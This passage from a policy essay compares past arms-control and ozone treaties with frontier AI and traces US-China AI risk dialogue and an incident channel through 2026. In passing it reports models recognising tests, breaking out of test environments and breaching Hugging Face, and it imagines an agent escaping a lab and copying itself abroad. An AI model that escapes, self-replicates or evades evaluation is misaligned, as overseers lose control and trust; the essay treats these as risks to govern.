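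Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials took the evidence to governments and manufacturers. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Dialogue Earth takes this as evidence that governments can act despite uncertainty.

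The American company DuPont, the world's leading CFC producer, had business reasons to support a treaty. It had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules would open a market for more profitable chemicals. They also attribute DuPont's support to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, finds that chemical companies opposed binding rules at first and later helped make them a success.

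Scientists still had influence under this explanation, since their work created the threat of regulation. The clearest evidence is from March 1988. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts that DuPont's chairman had just told the US Senate that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. That month an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had long known about the substitute, so the new findings probably explain the timing.

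The assessments may have mattered even more after the treaty. The protocol required governments to base later decisions on expert reviews of the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs rather than only halve it. Countries have since stopped 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

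Cheating was also hard to hide because scientists could measure banned gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The table compares the four cases with AI on five conditions that might explain why some warnings led to treaties.

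| Condition | Atomic control, 1946 | Missile defence, 1972 | Nuclear winter, 1983 | Ozone, 1987 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurement | For uranium | For interceptors and radars | Disputed | For CFC production and ozone | Mostly absent |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | None, only models | The ozone hole | Some incidents |
| Cheap alternative | None | Not building a costly system | None | Substitutes | None |
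| A way to verify | None that both accepted | Satellites | Difficult for very deep cuts | Trade data and air samples | Mostly proposals |
| Trusted contacts | Few | Unofficial meetings | Joint research | International research teams | Some |
| Result | No agreement | A treaty that lasted 30 years | No treaty of its own | A global phase-out | No binding agreement |

Both successful treaties had measurement, verification and a cheap alternative, so these three conditions fit the results best. Visible harm fits badly, because the plan that followed Hiroshima, the most visible harm of all, failed, and governments limited missile defences before they had hurt anyone. But four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions mattered, especially since the list leaves out relations between the countries.

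AI mostly lacks agreed measurements, because computing power is an increasingly poor guide to capability and models can recognise when they are being tested. But a treaty does not need to measure the danger itself, so the comparison with ozone may be too discouraging. The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, which both sides could count without agreeing on the chance of war.

AI has so far caused only some **visible harm**. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models had broken out of test environments, but these incidents hurt few people. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may need a crisis. The ozone hole was a crisis of that kind,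 but it left decades for repair, and a serious loss of control over AI might not leave that much time.

The largest difference from the ozone case is probably that frontier AI has no cheap alternative. A refrigerator works about as well with a gas other than CFCs, but a country that gives up more capable AI loses whatever that AI would have done, though narrower or better-controlled systems might serve some of the same purposes. DuPont also earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, while frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A leading AI company might still support rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals, as DuPont did.

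Satellites can help with verification by finding large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Barnard and colleagues had a similar problem, since a peaceful uranium plant looked much like a military one. They could rely on controlling the supply of uranium, and controlling advanced chips might work in a similar way because only a few companies can make them. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies already use AI throughout the economy, so controlling its supply would disrupt far more businesses than controlling uranium did in 1946.

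American and Chinese researchers have trusted contacts with each other, and the two governments have started to talk. But the Soviet scientists who discussed missile defence worked for the state, while many of today's leading AI experts work for competing companies that may not let them share what they know. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021, however, that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

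### The case made by Robinson and Üzümcü

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose work is perhaps the best support for their argument. In 2023 it confirmed that states had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. Its inspectors also visit private chemical plants in many countries, and an AI treaty would have to cover private industry too. But the major powers saw little military value in chemical weapons by the time they banned them, and Syria used them even after joining the ban.

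Others draw a different lesson from the same history. In its *Rome Declaration* (July 2026), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly said the world had a chance to avoid permanent nuclear fear and "failed", and warned of a similar danger with AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an agreement on AI-designed biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

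Treaties have limited nuclear weapons for decades without removing the danger of nuclear war. They therefore support Robinson and Üzümcü's argument only if partial control counts as governing a risk, and partial control may not be enough for superintelligence. The treaties do weaken the claim that rivals never accept limits on a powerful technology, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

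The ozone treaty also suggests that a first agreement can be modest. Its original cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, but it required governments to review the evidence regularly, and within three years they had agreed to a full phase-out. An AI agreement could start with weak limits and a fixed date for experts to reassess them. That would work only if the first review took place before the dangerous capabilities arrived.

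## How AI risk analysis passes between the United States and China

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so even a modest first agreement on frontier AI would need both governments. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American and Chinese experts had discussed similar ideas for years, but the two governments also had other reasons to talk.

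### How a warning becomes usable in a rival state

Chinese officials have good reasons to distrust an American report on AI risk. It may come from advisers to a government that restricts chip sales to China, and its recommendations are probably based on American law. Before officials can use the report's argument, someone they trust has to check it and restate it in terms their ministry already uses.

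Translation can change a report's argument because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system that goes wrong, while AI security means protecting a system from attackers or a country from its misuse. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* can cover all of these, along with political content that the government wants to suppress. A Chinese security agency can therefore take up a warning about loss of control without a new mandate. But negotiators could agree on a sentence about "AI safety" while thinking of different dangers.

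Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes Chinese rules, research and expert opinion in English in its *State of AI Safety in China*, first published in October 2023. Concordia's reports show that many Chinese researchers care about safety, which matters in Washington because opponents of restraint often argue that China does not. The reports do not show that the Chinese government would give up a powerful model. Concordia also has reason to present Chinese efforts favourably because it is based in Beijing.

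In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It is similar enough to Western companies' safety frameworks that an American evaluator could follow it easily.

Joint authorship makes an argument harder to dismiss as foreign. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and two prominent Chinese scholars, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue headed a committee of experts that advised the Chinese government on AI governance. An official in Beijing could cite the paper as Yao's or Xue's view without mentioning any Americans.

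### Unofficial talks between experts

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, who pass the results to their governments. Participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. If it goes badly, both governments can deny involvement.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began such a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the year before. The most public series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Bengio helped to convene. Its first four meetings each produced a statement:

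- At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, participants asked governments to register the most capable models and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.
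- In Venice in September 2024, they called for agreements on emergencies, under which national safety authorities would cooperate on incident reporting and contingency plans.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that countries could verify, and for developers to give assurances of safety before deploying advanced systems.

These statements show that senior scientists in both countries can agree on specific dangers, which gives diplomats a place to start. The Chinese signatories presumably thought their government would tolerate what they signed. But signing required little of them, and the statements are not independent evidence of wide agreement, because many of the same people attend the meetings, write the joint papers and advise governments.

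Some advisers can reach a leader directly. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who had met Xi Jinping that July, co-wrote an article urging the two presidents to start talking about limits on AI. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had warned senior officials in Beijing that a superintelligence built in China could threaten the government's hold on power, and that they had taken the warning seriously. The argument suited its audience, but only Musk has described its effect. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work as a teacher and scientist. The letter shows that Yao is in favour, but not that he and Xi have discussed catastrophic risk.

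### Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese officials wrote about losing control of AI before any of these safety dialogues began. In January 2021 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published guidelines that listed loss of control among AI's ethical risks, by which it meant AI behaviour that went beyond what developers had intended, understood or could control. That September, a government expert committee issued ethical norms asking developers to ensure that AI "is always under human control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative used the same phrase in October 2023.

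The committee on cybersecurity standards went much further in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024. It warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A revised version of the framework in September 2025 made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and referred to risks that threaten human survival.

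The framework is guidance, so Chinese developers can ignore it without breaking the law. China's main plans for developing AI barely mention AGI, so the officials who write about safety seem to take very powerful AI more seriously than those who write about growth. This may simply be because safety officials' job is to imagine bad outcomes.

Several ideas appeared in expert or advisory texts before governments adopted something similar.

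| Idea | Expert or advisory text | Official text |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | NSCAI's final report, March 2021 | Biden and Xi's statement, November 2024 |
| AI might copy itself and seek power | Beijing statement, March 2024 | China's framework, September 2024 |
| Governments should prepare for AI emergencies | Venice statement, September 2024 | Xi's Politburo remarks, April 2025 |
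| Safety authorities should cooperate on incident reporting | Venice statement, September 2024 | US-China agreement, September 2026 |

In the second row, the Beijing dialogue may have helped the framework's drafters make an old concern more specific, but no public evidence shows that it did. This row looks like the best evidence of influence because the gap was only six months and the experts had met in Beijing. However, the standards committee had named loss of control three years earlier, so the scientists did not introduce the concern. Self-replication was also a familiar idea by 2024, since OpenAI had let outside evaluators test GPT-4 for it before releasing the model in 2023. The framework's warning about self-awareness has no counterpart in the Beijing statement.

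When Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, he was using a phrase that had appeared in Chinese official texts for five years. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that his statement echoed, nearly word for word, what speakers including Bengio had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. Given the phrase's history in China, Xi did not need to take it from them. The similarity is still useful to diplomats, who can build on wording that a rival already accepts.

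### The talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The clearest result came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification and, as far as is known, did not require either country to change its plans. But both governments published it, so each could later hold the other to it.

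### The three summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The two governments discussed AI again on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative in New York for economic talks, Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

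Four days later, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump seemed to rule out any result. He posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). But Bessent had already proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, and both governments had accepted the idea by the end of the visit.

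The U.S. and Chinese governments described the result in almost identical sentences but used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

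The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title for the dialogue does not mean that the United States and China plan to discuss systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

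The differences grew when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither point. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". It uses that term only for Trump's words and uses "artificial intelligence"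 for Xi's.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Next round of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Guardrails, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI, Shenzhen | Mentioned for military decisions | Xi called for it in general |

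Bessent's account of the military agreement may be accurate despite China's silence, since leaders often discuss more than their officials publish and Xi's general phrase could cover weapons. But this understanding is weaker than the one in Lima because only the United States has announced it, so China could later deny having accepted it.

Bessent's wording also leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would affect a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. The second would still let an AI system choose many smaller targets, and few generals would want to hand a whole operation to a machine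 anyway. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The two governments have held at least one dialogue on AI within their trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced the first on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but officials had already met in Geneva in 2024. In the September agreement, the two governments promised another exchange in or by November.

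It is less clear whether that exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks had not happened, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The presidents themselves discussed AI on 19 November, and officials could count that as the promised exchange. By early December, no separate meeting of experts or officials was publicly known.

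The incident channel is also unfinished, at least in public. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou and starts copying itself onto servers in Virginia. American officials might take this for a Chinese cyberattack and retaliate. A prompt message from Beijing explaining that the laboratory had lost control of the agent could prevent that and help American engineers stop it. For this to work:

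1. The laboratory has to notice the escape and tell its own government.
2. Chinese officials have to decide that it is serious enough to report.
3. Someone in Washington has to receive the message and know whom to call.
4. The Americans have to believe it, even though a government that had launched an attack might send the same message.

Neither government has published which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The first step, getting a developer to report an incident, may be the hardest because developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, which would be far too slow for such a channel.

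A communication channel is also useless if one side does not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The memorandum may do more than the AI channel to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, since soldiers would probably have to respond first.

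### Why the two governments moved

Risk analysis clearly gave officials some of their ideas. Expert papers had proposed testing before release, incident reports and human control, and Bessent used similar language in his November speech. But the same proposals already existed in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved nothing, so something else must explain the timing.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may help explain why Trump and Xi agreed on a channel specifically for incidents in September, after signing nothing in May. However, they had already discussed guardrails in May, before the breach became public. *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that the two countries were in contact about AI. The UN panel published its brief on the breach two weeks later, so the brief did not start the talks.

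The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations and followed their schedule. The same finance and trade officials were also working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side. At the September summit, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months. Both governments wanted evidence that relations were improving, and an AI dialogue was easy to add. But trade probably doesn't fully explain the talks, because Bessent focused on an incident channel when the leaders could have announced something vaguer.

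A more suspicious explanation is that China offered talks on safety in return for chips. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. But the United States tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks. China may value the talks for their own sake, or it may think they require so little that it can continue them in the hope of getting chips later.

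Both leaders also had personal reasons to cooperate. Trump could present an understanding with Xi as his own achievement, and Bessent called the understanding on military AI a major result of the trip. Xi could appear as the responsible leader beside an American president who opposed regulation. He may also be sincerely worried about AI, since his party works hard to keep control of China and has reason to fear a technology that nobody controls.

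The available evidence suggests that the leaders' interest and the trade talks did most to determine when the governments acted, while earlier incidents and expert work influenced what they agreed on. This fits Kingdon's view that a solution generally has to be ready before a policy window opens. Experts can also help work out the details afterwards. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts met at Brookings in October to discuss how to conduct the new dialogue. Those discussions may prove more influential than the earlier ones because officials now have a channel to design.

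### Evidence against cooperation

The agreements so far do not require either country to slow down. In the two-state game described earlier, such a channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not change either side's incentive to race. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed AI.

The American chip restrictions of 16 November covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent insisted that the agreement on military AI was unrelated to competition, and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government can restrict a rival's technology and still negotiate with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But chips also matter for verification. Bessent said that China was developing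 its own chips and ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy. If China stops depending on American chips, monitoring devices built into them will reveal less about what it is doing.

The two countries also support different institutions. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A Chinese spokesperson was asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI and replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington rejects giving the UN that role, so the bilateral dialogue is one of the few places where both governments are willing to discuss AI risk. Their leaders could easily end it in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

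Each side suspects the other of using safety as a tactic. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", a complaint that Beijing shares. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips, after American politicians proposed building location tracking into them. Researchers regard such tracking as a way to verify compliance with an agreement, but the regulator saw it as espionage. The fear in Washington is that China will praise human control in public while using the talks to learn about American models and win back access to chips.

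Both suspicions are understandable, because even an insincere government would have endorsed everything agreed so far. Steps that carry more political risk would be better evidence of sincerity. If Beijing promptly reported an embarrassing accident at a Chinese laboratory, or Washington disclosed one at an American company before journalists found out, the other government would have more reason to believe the next warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
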